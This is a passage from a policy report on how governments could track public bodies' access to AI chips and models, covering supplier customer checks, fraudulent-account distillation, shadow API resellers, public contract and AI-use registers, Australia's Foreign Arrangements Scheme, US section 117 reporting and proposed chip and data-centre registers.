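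If Nvidia's limit applies to compute, it resembles the 50% test in section 744.23, since no Chinese tenant could be the majority user. But it falls far short of what section 744.24 requires. A data centre with 20,000 H100s could rent 9,800 of them to Chinese companies and stay within the limit. Those chips would total about 155 million TPP, nearly thirteen times the threshold for a licence.

A private limit can still have an effect, because few data centres can do without Nvidia's chips. Nvidia can also impose it without waiting for Congress or defending its authority in court. But Nvidia profits from every chip it sells to these operators, and the reported terms don't require it to publish what it learns or tell any government. The limit would not apply to a provincial government in Canada or a police force in Brazil, whose leases would count towards the 51%.

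## Contracts for access to AI models

Checks on customers who rent chips do not cover buyers who only use a model that the supplier runs. These buyers need neither servers nor engineers. Their staff type questions into a web page, or a program sends text to the model through an API, a connection between two pieces of software. A police department could start with a login and a purchase card. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists its normal licence fee for US government users at $15 a month each. At that price, the federal purchase card limit of $15,000 would cover 83 employees for a year.

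Access can also cost nothing at first. GSA has announced a 27-month agreement, expected to begin on 1 October 2026, under which federal agencies pay no licence fee for ChatGPT and half the usual price for what they use. OpenAI has extended the offer to all state, local and tribal governments. Like a free trial, such a deal would fall outside a reporting duty based on price until the usage bills grew.

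The supplier also decides which models are available. A unit that leases chips and loads Llama 3 will still be running Llama 3 next year unless somebody replaces it. A ChatGPT customer can often choose among several models, but OpenAI decides which ones to offer and when to retire them. When OpenAI bid for a Massachusetts contract in October 2025, its price list featured GPT-5. Its newer offer to governments includes GPT-6 Astra. An accurate register that recorded only the contract could therefore badly understate what the customer can now do.

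### Four ways to use a model

If the signals unit wants a model to summarise transcripts of radio traffic, it could get one in four ways, which leave very different records.

| Route | Who has a record of the deal | Who has a record of the use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with the developer | The unit and the developer | The developer, and whoever administers the unit's account |
| Cloud marketplace or reseller | The unit and the intermediary, and sometimes the developer | Whichever company runs the model, and the unit's administrator |
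| Installation on the unit's own or classified systems | The unit, the developer and, for a classified system, the officials who approved it | The unit |
| Open weights on the unit's own machines | Nobody, because there is no access contract | The unit, if it keeps logs |

Under a direct contract, the records of use can be quite detailed. OpenAI's *AI Assistant & Implementation Partner Response to questions* (2025), its answers to Massachusetts during the bidding, describes a system of credits for advanced features. A message to GPT-5 Pro uses 50 credits and a minute of voice 5. OpenAI expected a typical policy analyst to use between 3,500 and 5,000 credits a year, enough for at most 100 GPT-5 Pro messages. The customer's administrators can see how many credits each person has used, so they could spot an analyst who used 200,000, but they could not tell from the credits what the analyst had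 asked. If the signals unit administered its own account, the defence ministry would not see any of these records.

Intermediaries differ in how much they hide. Massachusetts bought ChatGPT through Carahsoft, a reseller of software to governments, but OpenAI wrote the offer and planned the training, so it knew who the customer was. In a cloud marketplace, the cloud company may run the model itself and add the charge to the customer's existing bill. The developer might then learn only the total use of the model by all the cloud company's customers, and the unit's ministry might see only a larger cloud bill.

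The developer of an installed model knows who signed the licence, but normally cannot see how the model is used once it is running on a closed network. Export paperwork is unlikely to fill that gap for a foreign buyer, because the November 2026 rule removed the US control on model weights (the trained parameters).

The fourth route, downloading published weights, leaves no access contract. The unit may click to accept a licence, and the download site may log an internet address. If the unit runs the model on rented chips, monitors can look for the lease. If it uses a server it already owns, the only other trace may be an old hardware invoice that doesn't mention AI.

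### Whom the suppliers will serve

Governments have mostly let suppliers decide how carefully to check their customers. OpenAI introduced a check on organisations in April 2025. A person verifies an organisation with a government-issued ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. The check makes it harder for one person to open many accounts, but an army captain with a valid ID could presumably pass it without telling the defence ministry.

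By September 2025, Anthropic already refused to serve customers in certain places, including China. That month, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled by those jurisdictions, wherever they operate, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. The company argued that Chinese law could compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an executive told the Financial Times that another aim was to limit military and intelligence use.

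A Singaporean laboratory that a Chinese company owns outright is clearly banned. Indirect ownership can be harder to judge. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60% of a Malaysian laboratory. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company only 36% of the laboratory, yet it controls the laboratory through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement does not specify how to calculate indirect ownership, though its broader language about control seems to cover this case.

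The strictest checks apply to cyber capabilities, because a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) proposed that access to advanced cyber capabilities should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". Individuals who join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme must pass identity checks, including a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential protected by a physical device, or lose the extra access.

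This gives OpenAI a better record of who uses its most sensitive models than most companies that rent out chips have of their customers. But all these checks test whether a customer meets the supplier's conditions. When the customer is a public body, none of the checks, as described, requires the supplier to ask whether the government above it knows about the account.

### Fraudulent accounts and unauthorised resale

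A supplier's customer list is unreliable if the supplier cannot keep out false accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged purpose was distillation, training one model on the output of another. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also described a single resale network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

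If these figures are right, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy but honest customer could easily reach. Anthropic says it identified the companies by comparing technical data across accounts, in some cases with help from industry partners. The accounts were on other companies' clouds as well as Anthropic's own service, so no single company's customer list would have shown the whole operation.

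The numbers are Anthropic's own, and its post does not include data that would let others check them. The company competes with all three laboratories, and the post uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which the company has long supported. The post also concedes that distillation is a common and legitimate technique when developers apply it to their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. The answer affects how bad the alleged conduct was, but it hardly changes the lesson for monitoring, which is that a supplier can have 24,000 names in its records and not know who its customers are.

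Better independent evidence comes from universities. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, including in countries where the developers don't offer it. Among papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 of which used a shadow service. They then searched public code for the same services and found 17 of them, used in 187 papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing.

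The researchers also checked which models three popular services were selling. They sent test questions chosen to distinguish between models and compared the answers with those of known models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed this identity test and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service but around 37% through the shadow services.

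Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports a charge of substitution but does not establish it, and that the results for three services may not hold for the other 14. Even so, a public university whose researchers use such a service would struggle to make an accurate declaration. Its only record may be a small reimbursement. The developer sees the reseller's account, and the researcher may be wrong about which model answered.

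PYMNTS's *AI Access Becomes New Commodity for Cybercriminals* (2026) relays a report that illegal access to AI models has become a key commodity for hackers interested in extortion, warfare and espionage. If thieves used a city's stolen login, the supplier's records would list the city as the user, and an auditor relying on them would blame the city for what the thieves did.

### Two American states and a Canadian province

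Publicly announced deals should be easy to monitor. In early 2026, Massachusetts announced that it would give about 40,000 executive-branch employees access to ChatGPT. That June, California reached a statewide agreement with Anthropic.

| | Massachusetts and OpenAI | California and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Three-year contract, through a reseller | Statewide agreement under which departments place orders |
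| Price | $13 per user per month, falling towards $9 as more staff join | 50% off each user's licence; no total in the state's announcements |
| Model | ChatGPT | Claude |
| Data retention | The state asked bidders for adjustable retention, including none at all | Not covered in the state's announcements |
| Use | State business only | Examples of use, but no list of what is forbidden |

The Massachusetts deal has the best-documented price. Hoodline's *Healey's ChatGPT Gamble Hands 40,000 State Workers an AI Sidekick* (2026) reports the fees per user, and CommonWealth Beacon's *What it means that a state AI assistant will handle your data* puts the cost at roughly $4.3 million a year. The two reports are consistent, since 40,000 users at $9 a month would cost $4.32 million a year.

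OpenAI had offered a lower price in October 2025. Its confidential bid, now on the website of the Boston radio station WBUR, quoted $7 per user per month for 40,000 licences, or $3.36 million a year. The difference of about $1 million might pay for additional services, but the published figures do not explain it. The bid also let the state move licences between employees, so the contract total would not show whether the tax office or the prison service was using them.

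Massachusetts published more about data handling than California did. Its request for bids asked for a zero-retention option and for activity logs that the state could export for audits. The two are compatible because a supplier can delete the text of conversations while the customer keeps a record of who logged in and when. If Massachusetts kept only those logs, however, an auditor could establish that a benefits clerk had used ChatGPT on a particular day but not why.

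Massachusetts' *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* says that ChatGPT's memory feature may retain details such as a user's preferences or role. It also forbids employees from opening separate ChatGPT accounts with their state email addresses. This ban helps the state keep its records in one place, though the state can't easily stop employees from using personal addresses.

The public had more trouble getting information. A critic of the deal, electerika, complained in *Healey's OpenAI state contract and why it matters to you* that the governor's administration would not release the contract. The Shoestring's *Massachusetts' AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026) later reported that the contract bars OpenAI from training models on the state's data. The news site had asked for the state's survey of AI uses, which listed 40, but officials withheld all details of 31 of them,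 along with cost and usage reports. In March 2026 the state's supervisor of public records ordered officials to show her the records privately so that she could rule on the refusal.

One of the nine disclosed projects helps Massachusetts' Medicaid programme handle calls about other insurance. The consultancy Accenture built it and hosts it on its own servers, outside the state's AI testing environment. The ChatGPT contract contains no information about this project. The survey was a better guide than the contract to what the state uses AI for, but unfortunately little of it is public.

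California is likely to have a good central record of its departments' orders for Claude. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership, providing Anthropic tools to state agencies* (2026) says that departments can buy Claude through a new state purchasing portal. Cities and counties get the same discount, but neither this announcement nor the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) makes clear whether they must order through the portal. If they can order directly from Anthropic, the company may know more about local governments' use of Claude than the state does.

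Both California announcements name agencies already using the model. For example, the motor vehicle department uses it to shorten waiting times, and the emergency services office uses it to look for flaws in state software. Neither announcement specifies the version of Claude, so readers can't tell how capable the flaw-hunting model is. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) points out that California made the deal while the federal government was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Federal officials could easily learn of the deal from the governor's press release, but the Pentagon's order to remove Claude covered only the Pentagon and its contractors.

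Governments can also announce an agreement before there is a contract to monitor. In June 2026 Quebec signed a memorandum with the Toronto company Cohere on using AI in the provincial public service. BetaKit's *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* calls it Cohere's first with a provincial government. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Quebec to explore using Cohere's AI tools in public service* that the agreement is non-binding and does not commit Quebec to any particular contract. Someone compiling a list of deals from headlines could easily record it as a purchase.

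### Should suppliers report their government customers?

Model suppliers already hold much of the information that a central government might want, and a law could require them to hand over some of it. In *Beyond Training*, the computer scientist Ansari (2026) argues that the case for making compute providers check customers and keep records also applies to companies that run models.

Access to models is hard to monitor because of the number of requests. Large training jobs come from a few identifiable customers, while a model supplier handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. A reporting duty limited to sales to public bodies would be more manageable, though nobody seems to have worked one out in detail. For instance, a supplier could list each government customer once a year, with the product, the number of users and any intermediary. A separate duty could require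 a report before any customer, public or private, receives restricted capabilities such as OpenAI's cyber models.

*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues against broad customer checks on AI and compares them to US bank reporting. In the year it cites, that system cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority, the IRS. The investigation count leaves out other agencies, so it probably understates what the reports achieved. But the comparison is a fair warning about vague reporting duties, because a supplier that faces penalties for missing a risky customer will report everyone who might be one.

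A list of government customers would be much less vague, because a supplier can check whether a city council has a ChatGPT contract without judging whether the council looks suspicious. The second duty would be harder to meet if it covered "cyber-related" work in general, which Cato thinks could include routine software patching. Suppliers could avoid most of that difficulty by reporting only accounts they had granted restricted access, since they have to identify those customers anyway.

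Cato's privacy objection applies most strongly to collecting what people type into a model. Researchers and journalists may stop asking how attacks work if they think an official will read the question. Records of which companies are testing which systems would also be very useful to a thief. Public bodies have a weaker claim to privacy about their contracts because they are spending public money, but residents whose medical or tax details appear in the prompts have a strong claim. Suppliers should therefore report their contracts but not the conversations. The government would then learn who has access and roughly how much, but would have to ask the customer what the access is for.

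For security, a supplier could send the entries for intelligence units to a small cleared office and publish only a total. This might satisfy a government monitoring its own units, but a French military unit would have good reason to object if an American supplier had to report its contract to Washington. The unit could turn to a French supplier or download an open model, and the United States would then lose information that the American supplier might otherwise have had.

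The objection hardest to answer is that users can evade monitoring. The Cato Institute notes that a user can spread tasks across accounts and suppliers or run an open-weight model on its own hardware. A ban on unregistered accounts, backed by an audit of card payments, would make it riskier for a public body to spread tasks this way, but no model supplier can report a body that runs an open-weight model itself. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control the use of models and found that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. He rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, a category that includes an army with its own servers.

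The case for reporting is therefore strongest where the supplier still runs the model and few customers have access to it. Cato accepts that it is sensible to know exactly who is using a laboratory's most capable systems when selected partners get early access. Reporting those partners would require little beyond the checks that suppliers such as OpenAI already run. Customers would also find it hard to avoid reporting by switching to an open-weight model, as long as no such model can do the same work.

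## What public buyers must already disclose

Suppliers seldom have to report their government customers, but many of those customers must publish something about what they buy or use. Taxpayers want to know where their money goes, and residents may want to know when software helps decide whether they get a benefit. Some national governments also want to know what agreements their provinces and universities make with foreigners. Nobody designed these disclosure systems to find compute leases, and each covers only some of the four questions about a deal.

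| System | Does a deal exist? | Who is behind it? | How large is it? | What is it for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal spending data | Usually, above the card limit | The agency and its direct supplier | In dollars | A short description |
| EU tender notices | Usually, above the tender threshold | The buyer and the winning bidder | In euros, sometimes with specifications | The buyer's description |
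| US federal AI inventory | Only by inference from a use | The agency, sometimes the supplier | No | Yes |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Only by inference from a tool | The public body, usually the supplier | No | Yes, in detail |
| Australia's register of foreign deals | Only if the other party is a foreign public body | The parties | No | Whatever the title reveals |
| US universities' reports under section 117 | Mostly when a foreign source is paying | The university and the source's country | In dollars | Rarely |

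### Contract databases

USAspending.gov is the US government's public database of federal spending. A contract entry lists the agency, the supplier, the amount committed, the dates, a product code and a short description. If an agency rented the signals unit's 256 H100s directly from a cloud company, the entry would show about $1.5 million. The agency might describe the purchase only as cloud services, because it doesn't have to specify the chips.

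The database records commitments of money, so an agency that starts renting GPUs with money already committed to a cloud account has no new contract to report.

The database also leaves out small card purchases and contracts whose disclosure would endanger national security. It includes the Defense Department's unclassified contracts, but only after a 90-day delay. A 90-day lease could therefore end before the public could read about it.

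USAspending records federal spending, so a state university appears in it mainly as a grant recipient. If the university spent $1.5 million of a grant on GPU time, the public could see the grant but normally not the lease.

The EU's system, Tenders Electronic Daily, is better suited to sub-national buyers because it covers provinces, cities and most public universities as well as ministries. Since January 2026, central government bodies have had to advertise most contracts for goods and services worth €140,000 or more, and regional and local bodies those worth €216,000 or more. After signing, the buyer has 30 days to submit a notice naming the winner. The advertisement can be more useful than the award notice, including to outside investigators, because a buyer who wants sensible bids for GPU servers has to specify what kind and how many.

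The EU system also has gaps. Buyers generally do not have to publish a separate result for each order under a framework contract. The EU's product codes date from 2008 and include none for rented AI chips, so a search by code returns all kinds of IT services. The rules also exclude intelligence contracts, and governments can withhold others to protect essential security interests. No one seems to have estimated what share of compute leases the EU or US system records.

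### AI inventories

An AI inventory lists a public body's uses of AI, whether or not it bought anything. According to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*, US federal agencies must compile and publish such an inventory at least once a year under the AI in Government Act of 2020 and a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest total at 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. About half of the latest total, 1,818, were in operation or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

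These figures are less precise than they look. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 agencies and has nearly the same total for 2025, but it reports a rise of only 69%, which implies that agencies listed about 2,140 uses in 2024. The most likely explanation is that agencies kept adding entries after the combined 2024 list came out, since the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* dates that list to 16 December 2024.

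Judging by NASA's figures, an inventory can miss many uses of AI. The agency reported 425 uses for 2025, according to FedScoop, up roughly 2,260% from a year earlier, which implies that it had previously listed about 18. NASA accounts for more than a fifth of the increase that OMB reported. It may well have started many new projects, but it is hard to believe that it used AI in only 18 ways in 2024. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the overall growth probably came from both new uses and better reporting, and she also named NASA as a factor.

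Brookings notes that agencies report their own AI uses and that some offices are unsure what to include in the lists. Some uses have no identifier, so nobody can reliably track them from year to year. The lists also omit AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting initiative.

The inventories are more useful for tracking what agencies use AI for. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) compared the inventories of 11 agencies and found that their reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while their total reported AI uses nearly doubled, from 571 to 1,110. Better reporting may again explain some of the growth in generative AI, but a roughly ninefold rise in one year suggests that access to models was spreading quickly.

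Uses do not match deals one-to-one, however. Fifty uses may depend on one ChatGPT contract, while a single use may depend on a model licence and two cloud accounts. An entry about summarising complaints also would not show how many chips the task takes.

The lists also arrive late. Under internal guidance, agencies were to publish their 2025 inventories by 2 December, according to FedScoop, but a government shutdown interrupted the work, and OMB's combined list did not appear until 14 April 2026. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the public inventory, so the signals unit would not be in it.

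A 2023 California law requires a narrower inventory. The state's technology department must list "high-risk" automated systems, which help make decisions with significant effects on people, such as those about jobs, housing or healthcare. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies and listed no such systems in its first report, although California's prisons were using software to score how likely inmates were to reoffend. The agencies may have reasoned that staff made the final decisions, but the law also covers systems that assist human decision-makers.

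Records under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard describe what an algorithmic tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. Central government departments have had to publish these records since February 2024 for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. Councils and police forces can choose whether to take part, and there are exemptions for national security.

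By January 2025, the scheme had only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In a National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, 37%, or about 32, said they were already using AI. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because many internal tools need no record and one body may have several tools. The collection has grown since, but it started slowly for a compulsory scheme. It would also miss most of what concerns a monitor of compute leases, since renting 256 chips for internal research requires no record.

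### Australia's register of foreign deals

Australia's Foreign Arrangements Scheme is the closest existing model for a national register of sub-national deals. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade runs it under *Australia's Foreign Relations (State and Territory Arrangements) Act 2020* and calls it a world first.

1. A state, territory, local council or public university checks whether the other party is a "foreign entity". This includes national, regional and local governments, public authorities, and universities that a foreign government substantially controls. It excludes companies that operate commercially.
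2. A deal between a state or territory government and a foreign national government (a "core" arrangement) needs the foreign minister's approval in advance.
3. For any other deal with a foreign entity (a "non-core" arrangement), the body notifies the minister before signing and encloses the draft. It need not wait for approval, but the minister can forbid the deal.
4. After signing either kind, the body has 14 days to send the minister the final text.
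5. The minister publishes the title, the parties and any decision about the arrangement on a public website.

Hospitals and state-owned companies that operate commercially don't have to notify anything. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2020) also lists exempt minor matters, such as agreements that deal only with flights, accommodation or visa applications.

Under these rules, the minister receives the whole text, which may contain the price and the specifications. The public sees little more than a title and two names, and the minister must withhold anything commercially sensitive or relevant to national security. A register of compute leases could divide information the same way, so that a government could check a police force's lease without publishing where the servers are.

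The minister can cancel or change arrangements, including those the minister approved earlier and those older than the law. The minister must consider information from the state about the effects, such as the cost of cancelling and whether the state could still buy the goods or services it needs. But the law expressly frees the minister from any duty of procedural fairness, so the state has no legal right to a hearing.

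A core arrangement that a state signs without approval is automatically invalid if Australian law governs it. If a body fails to give notice of a non-core arrangement, the minister can ask a court to order it to comply, but the arrangement stays in force in the meantime. A compute lease by a city or university would probably resemble a non-core arrangement, so a register modelled on Australia's would rely heavily on voluntary compliance.

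### Four cancellations and a great deal of checking

All four cancellations so far took place in April 2021, in the scheme's first months. NSW Liberals' *Decisions under Australia's Foreign Arrangements Scheme* reproduces the minister's statement. Two were Victoria's Belt and Road agreements with China, and the other two were its old education agreements with Iran and Syria. In the same statement, the minister approved an agreement between Western Australia and Indonesia on training in energy and mining.

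The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Foreign Arrangements Scheme Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 98 decisions in 2024, all approvals, and the department counted another 83 approvals in 2025. These decisions concern only core arrangements. Most arrangements on the register are non-core, and the minister normally makes no decision on those, so the scheme mainly produces information.

Much of the work falls on the bodies that have to decide what to file. Future Campus gives examples from Rosemary Huxtable's review: Monash University looked at 26,000 agreements and submitted 3,000, while the University of New South Wales examined 1,600 and submitted 800. So Monash checked nearly nine agreements for every one it filed. (The site's figure of 11,800 university agreements is probably too high, since it is close to the size of the whole register.)

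Part of the difficulty is deciding whether a foreign university is independent of its government. In its *Go8 submission to the Review of Australia's Foreign Relations* (2026), the Group of Eight, an association of research universities, complains that staff have to study foreign laws on matters such as censorship and academic freedom. It wants the government to provide guidance by country and name universities that have already failed the test of independence. A compute register would raise a similar question about who controls a provider, and having forty universities investigate the same company separately would be wasteful there too.

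The Victorian Government told the review that about 46% of the non-core arrangements it had notified were partnerships between its schools and schools abroad. The public register lists these alongside more sensitive agreements, and readers may not be able to tell them apart by title alone.

Parliament amended the scheme on 20 August 2026. According to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Stronger safeguards for Foreign Arrangements* (2026), the law now puts more emphasis on the national interest and covers arrangements involving Australian universities' overseas campuses. Universities will also have to assess whether research projects could harm the national interest. In its submission on the bill, the Group of Eight welcomed a move to a single notification for non-core arrangements and a more accurate public register.

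The requirement to assess research could alert a university to some uses of rented compute, such as a project to train a surveillance model with a foreign partner. But the university would assess the project, and the announcement mentions no new duty to report who owns the chips.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many arrangements public bodies have failed to notify, so Huxtable's favourable finding on visibility is a judgement about the arrangements on the register, not a measured rate of compliance.

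### American universities and foreign money

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act is older and applies only to universities and colleges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act* (2026), it covers public and private institutions that are accredited, receive federal financial assistance, and offer a bachelor's degree or a programme that leads to one.

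A university must report its gifts from and contracts with a foreign source if they total $250,000 or more in a calendar year. Because the total includes everything from the same source, a university can't avoid reporting by splitting a $300,000 contract in two. Universities report twice a year, after the fact, and don't need approval for the gifts or contracts, which makes the scheme much less intrusive than Australia's.

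For 2025, the U.S. Department of Education published data on more than 8,300 foreign gifts to and contracts with U.S. colleges, worth over $5.2 billion in total, or about $627,000 each. News From The States' *Education Department data shows foreign contracts gifts US colleges topped $5B* lists Qatar, Britain and China among the largest sources. The department's website now has data going back to 1986. Critics say the figures lack important context. A large payment from Switzerland, for example, might be a drug company funding a clinical trial.

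Compliance has been poor. In 2019 a Senate subcommittee examined American schools that had received over $250,000 from Hanban, the Chinese agency behind the Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture. Nearly 70% had failed to report the money. The following year, the Education Department said its investigations had led universities to disclose $6.5 billion they had previously left out, more than the total for all of 2025.

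Reports were missing partly because universities were careless, but the same Senate investigation also found that the department had issued no guidance on the reporting duty since 2004. A law can be in force for decades and still produce bad data if nobody explains it or checks the returns. The investigators could identify the missing reports because they had other evidence of what Hanban had paid. A compute register would also need a second source to check its entries against.

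The department has since changed how it runs the scheme:

- It opened a new reporting website on 2 January 2026 and tried to incorporate universities' comments on the old one, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *New Reporting Portal* (2025).
- In February it brought in the State Department to help with administration, as Ropes & Gray's *Department of Education Partners with Department of State on HEA Section 117* (2026) describes.
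- In June it set up a process for correcting old reports, announced in the U.S. Department of Education's *New Process for Amending Historical Section 117 Data* (2026).
- It plans to link transactions by 92 foreign entities to particular universities. The same notice, the U.S. Department of Education's *Reminder* (2026), warned that missing or inaccurate reports could lead to enforcement.

Congress may also widen the duty. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Recent Developments in Requirements for Disclosure of Foreign Funding by Universities* (2026) describes the DETERRENT Act, which the House passed in March 2025. The Act would lower the reporting threshold to $50,000 and require universities to disclose gifts and contracts of any value from certain "countries of concern". By April 2026 the responsible Senate committee had not scheduled a vote, and the bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before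 3 January 2027.

### A university rents chips abroad

Suppose a public university rents 256 H100s for 90 days. The chips are in Norway and belong to a Norwegian cloud company, but the university orders them through an independent reseller in its own country and pays about $1.5 million.

If the university is Australian, the Foreign Arrangements Scheme would not record the lease, even if the university bought directly from the Norwegian company. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *FAQs Australian Public Universities* (2021) confirms that the scheme normally excludes commercial corporations. Even a provider owned by a foreign government would be exempt if it operated as a business, according to the University of Adelaide's *Foreign Arrangements Scheme UoA due diligence explainer*.

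The answer could change if the chips belonged to a computing centre that a foreign ministry runs as a public service. The university would then have to notify the minister of a direct agreement with the centre. The public would see the agreement's title, perhaps "Agreement on computing services", and the names of the two parties, while the minister would also have the contract. But if the university signed only with the reseller, it would have no agreement with the centre and probably nothing to notify.

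There is one exception for companies. If the university had a research agreement with a foreign university that lacks autonomy, and rented the chips to carry it out, the lease could count as a "subsidiary arrangement". The minister could then cancel the lease along with the main agreement. Someone would first have to connect the lease to the agreement, and a reseller's invoice might not mention the research.

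An American state university would probably have nothing to report under section 117 either. The law treats a company as a foreign source if it was created solely under foreign law or acts as an agent for a foreign source. An American reseller that buys computing time and resells it on its own account usually meets neither condition.

Even a direct lease from the Norwegian company might not have to be disclosed. The statute defines a contract as an acquisition of property or services by the foreign source, and here the university acquires them. However, the department's notices refer to any university that "enters into a contract with a foreign source", which sounds broad enough to include a purchase, so a university would be wise to ask the department before treating such a lease as exempt.

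Section 117 would work much better if the Norwegian company were paying the university. The university would have to report a $1.5 million payment for training a model. The entry would show the amount and the country, but not that the university had used 256 chips or what the model was for.

An ordinary contract register could be more useful for the original lease than either of these schemes. New South Wales requires public bodies, including its universities, to publish contracts worth A$150,000 or more with private companies. A university in Sydney would have to list the reseller, the price, the term and a description of the service. A German university would normally have to advertise the purchase on Tenders Electronic Daily, and might specify 256 H100s in the notice.

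The Sydney entry would show that the university had bought computing services, and from whom. A reader who guessed that the university had paid $2.80 an hour for H100s would correctly estimate that it had bought around 550,000 GPU-hours. If it had instead rented newer chips at twice the price, the same guess would give double the true number of hours. The entry would probably not reveal who was using the chips or for what. It would name only an Australian supplier, so the reader would have no reason to suspect a connection to Norway.

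## Proposed registers of compute, leases and models

A contract database such as the one in New South Wales records a price and a supplier so that taxpayers can follow public money. A register designed for AI could also record the chip model, the number of chips and the final user. Researchers and governments have designed several such registers since 2023, but they disagree about whether an entry should describe a chip, a site, a lease or a model.

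The university described earlier rents 256 H100s in Norway through a reseller. A chip register would list 256 serial numbers and name the Norwegian cloud company as their owner. A site register would give the data centre's address and power supply. If the university runs Llama 3 on the chips, a model register might describe Llama 3 and name Meta. Only a lease register would connect the university to the chips.

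### Who owns each chip

The best-known design for a chip register comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a plan for checking that nobody breaks agreed rules on training large models. An inspector can't verify what a company did with its chips without knowing how many it has, so Shavit proposes a directory of their owners:

1. A group of governments monitors the factories that make advanced chips, for example with continuous video of key machines. In 2023 there were fewer than two dozen such factories.
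2. Companies that package and transport the chips keep a chain of custody. If any go missing, the last holder is responsible.
3. When a chip reaches its final owner, the directory links the chip's unique number to that owner.
4. The directory is updated when an owner resells a chip or one is damaged, and inspectors check a random sample of chips against it.

Individuals could be exempt if they own only a small fraction of the chips. Shavit concedes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023 and that governments may be unable to find many of them.

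*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require chipmakers, factories and their suppliers to tell an international body how many chips they made and where they sent them. Inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs papers and purchase data from large cloud companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a chip register could be working in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the idea as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no basic research.

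A chip register would help catch false lease filings, because a provider that owns 10,000 chips cannot lease out 15,000 unless it has rented some itself. But most owners rent their chips to others, so knowing who owns the chips and where they are reveals little about their use, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. Shavit's directory, for example, would not change when the university's lease began or ended.

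### Sites and clusters

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a separate register of data centres. It suggests including those that consume at least 1 megawatt, roughly enough to power 1,000 H100s, and possibly buildings that have no AI chips yet but could house them later. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on security policy, recommended tracking only data centres that can efficiently produce frontier models, and requiring them to check customers who use large amounts of compute.

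The EU already has a database of data centres, which it set up to monitor energy use. Since 2024, owners and operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of IT equipment have had to report figures such as energy and water consumption. By the same rule of thumb, 500 kilowatts would power about 500 H100s. The operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have or who rents them. Data centres used exclusively for defence are exempt from reporting.

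In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The government would then know how much hardware had arrived, but not which customers were using it.

China's central government wants better information about local computing centres for economic reasons. Provinces and cities helped pay for a building boom that left many centres underused. In May 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to give computing resources standard identifiers and to connect public computing centres across the country by 2028, so that customers elsewhere could buy their spare capacity. The state planning agency also reportedly began a nationwide assessment of data-centre projects. These efforts catalogue the supply of computing. The operator of a shared sales platform would also have records of orders placed through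 it, but a city that rented directly from a local centre might not appear in them.

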